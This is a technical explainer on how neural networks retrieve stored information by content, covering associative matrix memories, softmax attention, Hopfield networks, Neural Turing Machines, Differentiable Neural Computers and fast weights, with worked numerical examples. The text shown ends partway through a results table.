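# How Neural Networks Retrieve Stored Information: Content-Based Addressing and the Interpretation of Memory Reads

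## What does it mean to read a memory by its content?

Content-based addressing retrieves stored information by comparing a cue with what the memory holds, without naming a location. In ordinary computer memory, a program supplies an address, a number that identifies one cell, and the hardware returns that cell's contents. Many neural networks (programs built from simple numerical units joined by weighted connections) have no such addresses. They compare a cue, given as a vector (a list of numbers), with stored vectors and compute a result in which the closest matches count most. A memory read is the step in which a network turns a cue and the stored content into a vector it goes on to use.

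*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) illustrates the idea with a memory that holds the full journal reference of a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. The second author's surname and the year should be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". Lookup by address doesn't tolerate such errors, because an address that is wrong by one digit leads to another cell, whose contents may be unrelated.

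This tolerance makes a read harder to trace. With address lookup, anyone who inspects the program can see which cell an output came from. In a content read, every stored item may contribute according to how well it matches the cue, and the network passes on only the total. If the answer is wrong, the network may never have stored the right item, the cue may have matched a different one, or the read may have blended two items into something that fits neither. Each problem needs a different fix, and the output alone rarely shows which one occurred.

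Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that retrieval limits human and animal memory more than storage does, since information is often stored but out of reach. The distinction between storage and retrieval applies to any network that reads by content, whether or not they are right about brains. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, note that when an image model looks at one patch at a time, an observer can learn what signals it uses by seeing where it looks. A memory read offers the same benefit only if the observer can work out how much each stored item contributed.

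### Keys, values and queries

Three vectors describe most content reads. The query is the cue, the key is what the network compares with the query to match a stored item, and the value is what the item returns. Gershman and colleagues compare the arrangement to a book's index, where an entry helps a reader find the page but doesn't contain the explanation printed there. Keeping keys and values separate lets a network shape its keys to make items easy to tell apart and its values to carry what later steps need.

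Current networks usually compute the key, the value and the query from the same input, multiplying it by a separate matrix for each, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes for several families of model. These matrices are slow weights, meaning connection strengths that training sets and that stay fixed while the network runs. Training therefore determines what counts as a match, which may differ from what looks similar to a person. For example, two inputs that look alike may have keys at right angles to each other.

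### Where a running network can keep content

Slow weights hold what a network learned in training. They are the same for every input, so they cannot hold a name that first appeared a moment ago. The network can keep such recent content in its activity, in memory slots, or in connections that change as it runs.

The oldest way to store a network's memory is in the activity of its units. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each step to the next. In the conventional design, this state is a vector of unit activities, which the network recomputes at every step from the old vector and the new input. This one vector has to hold all the information the network keeps about the sequence, and no part of it represents one past item alone.

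A slot memory gives each item its own row. The Neural Turing Machine, for example, is a network that learns to read and write an external memory of this kind. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has something close to a slot memory. It appends a key and a value for every position in the text, so its store grows with the input. The items stay separate until the network combines them during a read.

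The third place is the connections. Fast weights are connection strengths that change with each input while the network runs, and so store recent content. Ba and colleagues presented them as a form of memory between activity and slow weights, one that holds far more than activity and changes much faster than slow weights. It holds more because *H* units have *H* activities but *H*² connections among themselves. Like activity, and unlike slots, fast weights superimpose all their items on the same numbers.

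### The simplest read: a sum of outer products

The usual way to store information in connections goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who in 1949 proposed that a connection changes lastingly when the neurons it joins are active together. A Hebbian update changes a connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Suppose one group of units carries the key k and a second group carries the value v. The connection from key unit j to value unit i changes by vᵢ × kⱼ. The change to all the connections is the matrix vkᵀ, the outer product of v and k.

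If the key is k = (0.6, 0.8) and the value is v = (2, −1), the update produces a matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). To read the memory, the network sets the key units to a query and passes their activity through the connections, which is the same as multiplying the matrix by the query. When the query is k itself, the first value unit receives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2 and the second receives −0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −1. The read returns v exactly because k has length 1.

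To store several pairs, the network adds their outer products into one matrix:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

A read with query q multiplies M by q. Since kᵢᵀq is a single number, the dot product of key and query, the result rearranges into a weighted sum of the stored values:

Mq = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (kₙ·q) vₙ

If the query is meant to fetch v₁, the first term is the wanted value, scaled by how well the query matches k₁. The other terms add up to the interference, the unwanted contribution from items whose keys overlap with the query. Kohonen (1972) published this memory with the same split in *Correlation Matrix Memories* and called the interference crosstalk. The interference is zero when all the keys are at right angles to one another.

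Two overlapping keys are enough to show what happens otherwise. Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, with a dot product of 0.6. The query k₁ returns

Mk₁ = v₁ + 0.6 v₂

The read returns the wanted value in full plus 60 percent of the other value. If the values are single numbers, say v₁ = 10 and v₂ = −5, the read gives 7. A memory that stored only the value 7 under the key k₁ would give the same result, so nobody could tell from this output which of the two memories produced it.

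v₁ can still be recovered from the matrix. The first column is v₁ + 0.6v₂ and the second is 0.8v₂, so the query (1, −0.75) cancels v₂ and leaves v₁. Constructing that query requires knowing k₂. Munkhdalai and Trischler (2018) note in *Metalearning with Hebbian Fast Weights* that the optimal linear memory builds a similar correction into the matrix by replacing the transposed keys with their pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse). For two pairs like these, the interference comes from how the network writes and queries, not from a lack of capacity.

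The same arithmetic applies to partial cues. Kohonen showed that an incomplete key still retrieves its item if what remains correlates strongly with the original. In one simulation, he stored two patterns on a grid of 140 elements, using 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. When he used fragments of the patterns as keys and applied a threshold to the output, most of each pattern reappeared. He attributed the gaps to the missing connections. Each stored pattern was both key and value, which is called autoassociative memory.

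A partial cue can also mislead. Erasing the second component of k₂ in the two-key example leaves the query (0.6, 0), whose dot product is 0.6 with k₁ but only 0.36 with k₂. The read therefore returns more of the first value than the second, because the erased component was the one that set the two keys apart.

### Sharpening the match with a softmax

A network that keeps its keys separate can process the match scores before it uses them. The common choice is the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

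weight on vᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the read is a weighted average of the stored values. The number β sets how strongly the average favours the best match. Transformers fix β according to the number of dimensions in the key and query vectors, but training can have the same effect as raising β by increasing the magnitude of those vectors.

For the query k₁ in the example, the scores are 1 and 0.6. At sharpness 1 the weight on v₁ is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60. At sharpness 10 it is 1/(1 + e^−4), about 0.98. The last column of the table gives the weight on v₁ after the network stores a third item under the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the query.

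| Read with query k₁ | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Weight on v₁ with a third item stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of outer products | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Softmax, sharpness 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Softmax, sharpness 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At sharpness 1, the softmax produces slightly more interference than the plain read, with a ratio of v₂ to v₁ of 0.67 rather than 0.6. Raising the sharpness suppresses v₂ by turning a modest gap between scores into a large gap between weights. The third item has a score of zero, so in the plain read it contributes nothing and leaves the weight on v₁ unchanged. In the softmax it still receives some weight, because *e*⁰ is 1, and this reduces the weight on v₁. Munkhdalai and Trischler describe this as greater interdependence among the coefficients. A softmax weight therefore measures how an item compares with everything else in the store, and it can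 fall even when neither the item nor the query has changed.

Sharpening the softmax does not correct a query that points toward the wrong key. With the damaged cue (0.6, 0), a softmax at sharpness 10 puts a weight of about 0.92 on v₁, the wrong value, so the output is now close to a clean copy of v₁. Gershman and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the network takes only the best match, retrieval is ideal without noise, but a small disturbance can cause a large error.

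The softmax also restricts how items can be stored. It needs a separate score for each item, but the matrix M merges the items before any query arrives. *Biological learning in key-value memory networks* (Tyulmankov, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural layout that keeps the scores separate. Each slot has one hidden unit, whose incoming connections hold the key and whose outgoing connections hold the value. A query excites each hidden unit according to how well it matches that unit's key, the softmax sharpens the pattern, and the output units add up the values, all in one pass.

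### Repairing a pattern: the Hopfield network

The other basic form of content read takes many passes. In a classical Hopfield network, the cue is a starting state for the whole network, and the answer is the state in which the network stops changing. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a modern account of this network and notes that Amari, Anderson, Kohonen and Little had all worked on associative or recurrent memories before Hopfield's 1982 paper. Hopfield's contribution was to combine such a memory with an argument from physics that the network will reach a stable state.

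Each of the N units is either +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of N such values. The network stores its patterns by the Hebbian update, with every pattern serving as both key and value. To set the connection between units i and j, it multiplies each stored pattern's values at i and j, adds up the products, and divides by N. No unit connects to itself. To recall a memory, the network picks one unit at a time and adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by its connection to the chosen unit. It sets the chosen unit to +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and repeats this until no unit changes.

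The input to a unit splits into a wanted term and interference from the other patterns, as the linear read does. The overlap of the current state with a pattern is their dot product divided by N, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for an unrelated pattern. The input to unit i is approximately the wanted pattern's value at i times its overlap, plus the corresponding terms for all the other patterns. The unit keeps only the sign of this input, so the interference has no effect unless it is large enough to reverse the sign set by the wanted term. Each corrected unit raises the overlap with the wanted pattern, which strengthens the wanted term for units updated later.

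Dehghani shows this in a simulation with 400 units and 18 random patterns. The cue is one of the patterns with 28 percent of its units flipped, so its overlap with the original starts at 0.44. The 17 other patterns add interference with a typical size of about 0.2. At those values, updating every unit once from the original cue would leave roughly 2 percent of the units wrong. In the simulation, repeated updates corrected all the errors, bringing the overlap to 1.

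The network must come to rest because of a quantity that Hopfield called the energy, by analogy with magnetic materials:

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. Whenever a unit flips to agree with its input, E goes down. The network has finitely many states, so the flips must stop. The proof requires that connections have equal strength in both directions and that units update one at a time. If all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever.

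A network can settle into a stable state that is not the right memory. Hopfield tested networks of 30 units that stored five patterns. When the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most five units, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. When it differed in twelve units, the rate fell to about 20 percent, twice what chance would give. From random starting states, about 85 percent of runs ended in a stored memory, and 10 percent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Some such states are mixtures of stored patterns. For example, a state in which each unit takes its majority value across three stored patterns can be stable in a large network, even though it was never stored. A stable output is therefore weak evidence that the network has retrieved a stored pattern.

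Hopfield saw his network's ability to retrieve one memory instead of a blend as its advantage over linear memories like Kohonen's. A linear memory given a cue made of 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another returns the two outputs blended in the same proportions. The sign rule makes Hopfield's network settle, with high probability, on the stronger of the two.

The softmax read makes a similar but softer choice. Later versions of the Hopfield network let the units take any value and use a different energy. As Dehghani sets out, their update replaces the current state with a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns. When the keys and values are both the stored patterns, and the sharpness has the value that transformers use, one update is identical to a transformer's attention step for a single query. But a transformer generally learns separate keys and values, so the vector it retrieves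 is not a corrected version of its query. It also normally passes the result to a different layer instead of repeating the read until the result settles.

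## How does a network with a separate memory choose what to read?

A network with a separate memory reads by computing a weight for every slot and taking the weighted average of the slots' contents. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) described a network that learns to produce such weights in *Neural Turing Machines*. It has a controller, which is an ordinary neural network that takes the input and produces the output, and a memory matrix whose rows are the slots. At each step, the controller also outputs settings for one or more read heads. Each head turns its settings into the weights for one read. Like softmax weights, these are never negative and add up to 1.

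The network averages the memory rows because training needs an output that changes smoothly. If a head picked a single row, a small change to the controller would usually leave the pick unchanged, which would give no indication of how to adjust the controller. With an average, every small change in a weight changes the output slightly. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) explains that "chooses" is shorthand: the network's way of using the memory results from training, which compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the controller until they agree more often.

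### One read, step by step

The Neural Turing Machine begins a read by comparing the contents of memory with a query. The controller emits this query, which Graves and colleagues call a key, along with a positive sharpness β. The head computes the cosine similarity between the query and each row, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their magnitudes. A softmax with sharpness β then turns the similarities into content weights.

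The remaining steps work on locations and ignore what the rows contain. First, a gate g between 0 and 1 blends the content weights with the weights the same head used at the previous step:

blended weights = g × content weights + (1 − g) × previous weights

Next, the head shifts the blended weights along the rows, for example by one place forward, wrapping round at the end of the memory. The controller emits a distribution over the allowed shifts, so the head can mix a shift of one place with no shift, which blurs the weights. To reduce the blur, the head raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and divides each result by their sum.

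Suppose a memory has five rows whose similarities to the query are 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The content sharpness is 5, and the head's previous read was entirely from row 4. The gate is 0.9, the shift moves 90 percent of the weight one row forward and leaves 10 percent in place, and γ is 2.

| Weights after | Depends on | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of similarities | content | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
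| Blending with previous weights | last read | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Shift | location | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Final sharpening | none of these | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The read takes 94 percent of its output from row 3, although the query matched row 2 best. To work out which row the query matched, an observer needs the content weights, the gate and the shift as well as the final weights, which on their own might suggest row 3.

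With the gate at 1 and no shift, the head reads by content alone. With the gate at 1 and a shift, it finds a match and reads a neighbouring row, as in the table. With the gate at 0, it ignores the query and steps through the rows from its previous position. Graves and colleagues included location because some computations have to work whatever the stored values are. For example, a procedure that multiplies x by y must find both variables without knowing their contents. In principle, content-based addressing could also find a row by location if each row stored a position label to match. In their experiments, though, some forms of generalisation depended on built-in location shifts.

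Write heads compute their weights by the same steps. A write first erases part of each row in proportion to that row's weight, then adds new content in the same proportion. If the weights are spread over several rows, each of those rows holds a mixture of old and new content, so even a slot memory stores items separately only when each write puts nearly all its weight on one row.

### What the read weights showed on simple tasks

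The weights are easy to plot, with one row per slot and one column per time step. Graves and colleagues used such plots to work out what their trained networks were doing.

In the copying task, the Neural Turing Machine saw a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, it copied sequences of 30 and 50 with few mistakes. At 120, it duplicated one vector, which pushed everything after it back a step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps, failed on sequences not much longer than 20. The plots showed the Neural Turing Machine writing each vector to the next row, then reading the same rows in the same order. Graves and colleagues inferred a short program that jumps to the starting row by content and then moves forward by location.

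In their associative recall task, the network saw a sequence of items, each made of three vectors, then saw one item again and had to produce the item that came after it. (Later tests with the same name usually ask for the value paired with a key.) In the test episode they plotted, the head seemed to jump straight to the answer, although it had no way of knowing the answer's content. The write weights showed how it did this. At the marker between items, the controller had written a compressed summary of the item just finished. When the query item arrived, the controller computed the same summary, matched it by content, and shifted one row forward to the start of the next item. The network learned this within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had not reached zero error after a million. With a feedforward controller, which has no memory of its own, the network was nearly perfect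 on sequences of 12 items, twice the training maximum.

The network used a different strategy for a sorting task, in which it received 20 vectors, each with a priority score, and had to output the top 16 in order. It wrote each vector to a row that was close to a linear function of the vector's priority, then read the rows in order. Because the vectors were sorted as they were written, the reads needed no content match.

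The plots also point to a likely cause of an error in another task, where the network predicted the next bit of a binary sequence. The probability of each bit depended on the previous five bits. The network returned to the same row whenever the same five bits recurred, apparently to keep a count there. When it made one clear mistake, the preceding bits were 01101, but it seemed to have read the row for 01111.

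These accounts are interpretations of a few test episodes and do not establish whether read weights explain behaviour in general. An LSTM controller can carry earlier reads in its own state, so the weights at one step may not reflect everything the output depends on. Graves and colleagues note that a feedforward controller makes the network easier to interpret for this reason.

### Allocation and links in the Differentiable Neural Computer

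The shifts in the Neural Turing Machine are useful only if related items sit in neighbouring rows. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists three problems this causes: nothing stops two blocks of rows from overlapping, the network cannot free rows it has finished with, and when the write head jumps, the network loses the order of writes before and after the jump. The paper's Differentiable Neural Computer replaces the shifts with two other mechanisms.

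The first helps the network choose where to write. The network keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for each row, raises it when it writes there, and can lower it after a read. The write head can then write to an unused row anywhere in memory, or use a content match to find and update an existing row.

The second mechanism records order in a table of links. The entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i straight after row j. If it wrote to row 7 and then to row 2, a head that has just read row 7 can follow the link forward to row 2. Following the links for a whole set of weights is one matrix multiplication. Each read head mixes three sets of weights:

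read weights = π₁ × backward links + π₂ × content match + π₃ × forward links

The three π values add up to 1 and directly show how much each read relied on content and how much on order.

Graves and colleagues plotted these values for a network navigating part of the London Underground. The network had trained only on random graphs. At test time it received 84 connections, each a triple of departure station, arrival station and line, followed by a starting station and a list of lines to take. It named the right stations on 98.8 percent of random seven-step routes. In the plotted example, the network had written each triple to its own row. While it answered, one head followed forward links to fetch the instructions in order, and the other used content matches to find the next connection. A decoder, here a separate logistic regression classifier that predicts a triple from a vector, showed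 that the last query contained a departure station and a line but no destination. The row it matched held the complete triple, with Tottenham Court Road as the destination.

This is pattern completion in which each part is recorded: the question, the row the network found, and the missing piece that row supplied. The network was less consistent than this example suggests. When the shortest route had four steps, it found a shortest path for 55.3 percent of station pairs. The best LSTM in the comparison averaged 37 percent on the first and easiest training level of the route-following task.

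In a block puzzle, the read heads went to the rows that held the instructions for the chosen goal. Those rows also held part of a plan. From the memory just after the network had written a goal, many steps before it had to act, a decoder could predict the network's first move with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent from the frequencies of the moves alone. Knowing which input a row came from is therefore not enough to know what a read of that row returns.

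### When the stored value spoils the match

Both of these networks compare a query with a whole row and return that row, so it serves as both key and value. Memory networks, a parallel line of work, use separate keys and values. According to Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, the first version, from 2014, selected the single pattern with the largest dot product. End-to-end memory networks replaced that hard choice with a softmax, which led to the key-value attention of transformers. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) contrasts memory networks with the Neural Turing Machine, which added the slot-based mechanism for both reading and writing.

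*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) describes how a memory network answers questions by first loading the text into memory and then querying it several times. Several reads are necessary because one answer may depend on another. To answer "Where is the football?" from "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football", the network needs one read to find who has the football and another to find where that person is. Some of the best early results came from training that also specified which stored sentences to use. The end-to-end version was trained without these labels and failed 6 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, the set of artificial question-answering tasks that includes the football example.

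In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) found that the main weakness in the Differentiable Neural Computer's content reads was the lack of separation between the part of a memory row used for lookup and the data stored with it. In their example, a network marks the start of a sequence with a tag in one element of a row and uses the rest of the row for data. To find the start again, it sends a query with only the tag filled in. Cosine similarity divides by the magnitude of the whole row, so the data affect the score even though the query contains only the tag.

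Suppose a memory has 16 rows of 50 numbers, and each row consists of a tag and 49 data values of +1 or −1. The tag is 1 in one row and 0 in the others. The query is 1 in the tag position and 0 elsewhere, so its similarity is 1/√50, or about 0.14, to the tagged row and 0 to every other row. At sharpness 10, the tagged row gets a weight of only 0.22, and the other 78 percent of the read comes from rows without the tag. Raising the sharpness to about 52 would raise the weight to 0.99, but the sharpness needed depends on the magnitude of the row's data, which the network has not yet read.

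The wrong row can also have the higher cosine similarity, because the measure depends on the length of the whole row, including its data. For example, a query might be 1 in two positions and 0 everywhere else. A row that matches both positions and holds data with a squared length of 14 has a similarity of 0.35 to this query, while a row that matches only one position and holds data with a squared length of 1 has a similarity of 0.5.

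The repair is a mask. The controller emits a number for each element and multiplies both the query and the stored rows by these numbers before comparing them:

similarity = cosine(query × mask, row × mask)

A mask that keeps only the tag raises the first example's similarity to 1 and its weight to more than 0.999. Csordás and Schmidhuber kept every mask value above a small floor (0.1 in their experiments) because masks that reach zero can block the training signal. With that floor, the weight is still above 0.99. In the second example, a perfect mask gives the full match a similarity of 1 and the half match a similarity of 0.71.

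One experiment tested whether the network used its mask flexibly. Each stored item had two halves, and the network first had to return the second half when given the first, then the reverse. When the task switched, the active part of the mask changed to nearly its complement. A memory with fixed keys and values could search by only one of the halves.

Csordás and Schmidhuber also fixed the way the network frees rows. The original network lowered a row's usage value but left its content in place, so a search for a tag could find an old, supposedly free row that scored as well as the current one. Their version wipes the row's content. On bAbI, masking and wiping together cut the mean error from 16.9 to 9.5 percent. Masking seems to account for most of this. When a third change was also included, wiping without masking gave an error of 15.3 percent, and masking without wiping gave 10.5 percent.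 The original network's headline result on bAbI, a mean error of 3.8 percent, came from a single selected network. Csordás and Schmidhuber list the average over its training runs as 16.7 percent.

The third change sharpened the links between rows. Each imprecise write adds noise to the link table, and the noise compounds when the network follows several links in a row. In a repeated-copying task, judging by the π values, the network relied almost entirely on content when the links were noisy, perhaps using a learned counter as its query, but followed the links through every block once they were sharpened. Since the task was the same in both cases, a trained network may be reading by content to work around noisy links.

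### Reading only a few slots

A full read uses every row, so it takes more computation as the memory grows. Rae and colleagues restricted each read to the few best matches, typically 4 or 8, and set all other weights to zero. To find these matches without comparing the query with every row, they used an index that searches for approximate nearest neighbours. With a million rows, their model took 7 milliseconds for one forward and backward pass, compared with 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine.

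The restriction did not hurt learning in tests. The sparse network learned to copy about as efficiently as the dense ones, and it learned associative recall and sorting faster. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it handled sequences of 200,000 steps. A sparse version of the Differentiable Neural Computer solved all but one of the 20 bAbI tasks. Rae and colleagues aimed at speed, but a sparse read is also easier to trace, because rows outside the short list contribute exactly nothing at that step, whereas in a dense read over a million rows, individually tiny weights can add up to a large share of the output.

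### One Hopfield update as an attention read

The mathematics behind the match between attention and one update of the later Hopfield networks also explains when a read returns one item and when it returns a blend. Ramsauer and colleagues start from an energy for a state ξ that can take any real values, with stored patterns x₁ to x_N:

E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The first term falls as the state lines up with a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The gradient of E is the state minus a softmax-weighted average of the patterns. Setting the state equal to that average gives the update, where X is the matrix with the patterns as its columns:

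new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

Repeating this update brings the energy down to a stationary value. To obtain attention, Ramsauer and colleagues compute the patterns and the states from other vectors with learned matrices, set β to 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the keys, and multiply the result by a further matrix. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, one update is then

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

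which is the transformer's attention formula. The weights depend only on queries and keys, so an analysis of which items a read selects carries over to transformers, which learn their values separately.

One update is enough to retrieve the wanted pattern when it is well separated from the rest. The separation Δ is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. If the query is the pattern itself, the combined weight of the other N − 1 patterns is at most about (N − 1) exp(−βΔ). With 1,000 patterns, that is less than 0.001 when βΔ = 14, but when βΔ = 7 the wanted pattern may get only slightly more than half the total weight.

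The number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with their dimension, while the classical network's capacity grows only linearly. However, the proven guarantee is small at low dimension. In one of the paper's settings, with 20 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula guarantees only about seven patterns.

When several patterns lie close together and far from the others, the update can settle near their average, in what is called a metastable state. When no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of everything stored. Ramsauer and colleagues report that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over all items, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) traces part of the problem to the softmax, which never gives any item a weight of exactly zero and so prevents exact convergence.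 Its sparse alternative can retrieve a stored pattern exactly while keeping the exponential capacity.

### Slots written by local rules

Unlike a computer, a brain has no program to assign each new item to a free row. In the layout used by Tyulmankov and colleagues, each slot has one hidden unit, with the key on its incoming connections and the value on its outgoing ones. They asked whether connections could write such a memory using only signals available locally.

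The value is easier to store than the key. Once the key is in place, presenting the input activates the matching hidden unit, a second signal sets the output units to the value, and an ordinary Hebbian update links them. The key needs a different rule, because before the write nothing makes the chosen hidden unit more active than the others. In Tyulmankov and colleagues' model, a separate signal selects one hidden unit, and its incoming connections copy the input's activity. This rule is not Hebbian, because it doesn't depend on the hidden unit's own activity. When they let training adjust the form of the rule, the resulting rule didn't depend on that activity either.

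Recall was tested from patterns in which 60 percent of the entries had been set to zero. When the selecting signal visited the hidden units in turn, the key-value memory stored about as many patterns as it had hidden units, and each further pattern overwrote the oldest one. When each unit was selected at random, the capacity fell to about 0.16 patterns per unit, close to the classical Hopfield network's 0.14. The comparison somewhat favours the key-value memory, which has twice as many connections for the same number of units.

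This memory still has slots, with a hidden unit in place of each row. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, object that the brain more plausibly spreads each memory over a small group of neurons that also take part in other memories. In their version, an input activates a fixed number of hidden units, the ones that respond most strongly, and each unit connects to only some of the inputs. The connections of the winning units then move part of the way towards the new pattern:

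new weight = old weight + ε × (input − old weight)

With ε = 0.3, an input of 0 lowers a connection from 1 to 0.7, so the new memory weakens the old one without replacing it. As new items kept arriving, this network retained older memories better than a fixed-size version with one unit per memory, but retained the most recent ones slightly less well.

Reads are harder to trace, however, when memories are distributed across hidden units. With one hidden unit per memory, the unit's activity is the weight on that memory. In the distributed version, each unit holds parts of many memories, so its activity alone does not identify which one the read returned.

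Bhandarkar and McClelland also built a small attention-only transformer that stores its keys and values in connections. One variant performed nearly as well as the standard version on a task that required the network to use later errors to improve how it encodes earlier inputs. The model still writes separate key-value pairs, and the researchers leave combining it with distributed storage to future work. The results support slot-like retrieval from connections in small models, but whether it would work in a full language model remains open.

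### Where slot memories stand now

Memory slots remain central to language models, but most of these models don't learn where to write. Rae and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that networks with an external memory had had limited success in real applications, and Tyulmankov and colleagues note that good writing strategies are difficult to learn. The transformer avoids that difficulty by only appending to its memory, so training has to shape what it stores and how it reads, but not where it writes. However, according to Bhandarkar and McClelland, the resulting store may have to cover millions of past steps.

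*Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) returns to the older design, which combines a content match, interpolation, a shift of at most one place, and sharpening. In the original, each read depends on the weights from the previous step, so the network must process a sequence in order, whereas a transformer can process all positions of a training text at once.

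## How does a network read what is stored in its own changing weights?

A network that stores content in its weights reads it by passing the current activity through them, with no addressing step. The result is the memory read. Because earlier inputs have changed the weights, the same activity can give different results at different points in a sequence. Ba and colleagues count the lack of an addressing step as an advantage over the Neural Turing Machine, because a network that updates all its fast weights at every step needs no mechanism for deciding where or when to write and read.

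A read from changing weights produces only an output vector, without the list of read weights that a slot memory gives us to plot. Some networks also combine fixed and changing parts in the same connections, so their output mixes what the network has stored with what it would have computed from the current input alone.

### One network that programs another

Early proposals let connections change during use but gave the network no way to learn what the changes should be. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut gave every connection a slow part and a fast part. Irie and Gershman recount that Hinton and Plaut trained both parts by the same gradient descent, only at different learning rates. Schmidhuber's fast-weight programmers, published in 1991 and 1992, made the changes learnable. A slow network takes the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which produces the answer. Training adjusts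 the slow network's weights.

The number of connections is an obstacle. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 connections, and a slow network that set each one separately would need 10,000 outputs. Schmidhuber's 1992 version needs only 200 for the write, because the slow network produces a key and a value of 100 numbers each and their outer product changes the whole matrix:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

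yₜ = Mₜqₜ

M is the fast network's weight matrix, which starts at zero, and yₜ is the read at step t. These operations are the same as those of Kohonen's memory, except that a trained network now supplies the keys, values and queries. The saving limits each step to storing one key-value pair.

If the network answers wrongly at step 50 because it wrote a poor key at step 3, gradient descent traces the error back through the read and the fast weights to the slow weights that computed the key, and adjusts them. A direct implementation would have to keep a copy of the fast-weight matrix for every step in between, so practical versions recompute the matrices or process the sequence in chunks.

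Schmidhuber also argued that fast weights are economical. Networks have far more connections than units, so fast weights bring the amount of changing information closer to the amount of trained information.

### Repeated reads in a recurrent network

Ba and colleagues added fast weights to an ordinary recurrent network in 2016. Their fast weight matrix A changes at every step:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

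Here h(t) is the vector of hidden activities, η is the strength of the write and λ is a decay rate. In most of their experiments η was 0.5 and λ was 0.95, so a stored state lost half its strength after about 13 steps. The hidden state is both key and value, so the memory is autoassociative, like Hopfield's.

To compute the next hidden state, the network first forms a preliminary version from the slow weights alone:

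h₀(t+1) = f(Wh(t) + Cx(t))

W and C are slow weight matrices, x(t) is the input and f is the units' nonlinearity. The network then reads the fast weights several times in an inner loop:

hₛ₊₁(t+1) = f([Wh(t) + Cx(t)] + A(t)hₛ(t+1))

The part in square brackets stays the same throughout the loop. Each pass adds a read from the fast weights, which pulls the state towards the past states it resembles, and the next pass uses this altered state as its query. Ba and colleagues showed that each read is equivalent to a form of attention over past hidden states. The loop resembles settling in a Hopfield network, but it runs for a fixed number of passes, and the bracketed term adds the current input to every pass. The size of a read depends on the magnitudes of the hidden vectors, so it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. To prevent this, the network rescales the summed inputs on every pass,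 a step called layer normalization.

The associative retrieval test used strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c". Each string pairs letters with digits, then repeats one letter after two question marks. The network must give the digit paired with that letter, which is 9 in this example. It reads one character at a time. The hidden state at the digit 9 can carry a trace of the preceding c, because the slow recurrent connections pass activity forward. The final c can then serve as a partial cue for that state, which also contains the 9.

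Ba and colleagues trained on 100,000 strings and tested on 20,000. They compared the fast-weight network with a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and an LSTM with an added associative memory.

| Network | Error with 20 units | Error with 50 units | Error with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Associative LSTM | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
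| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

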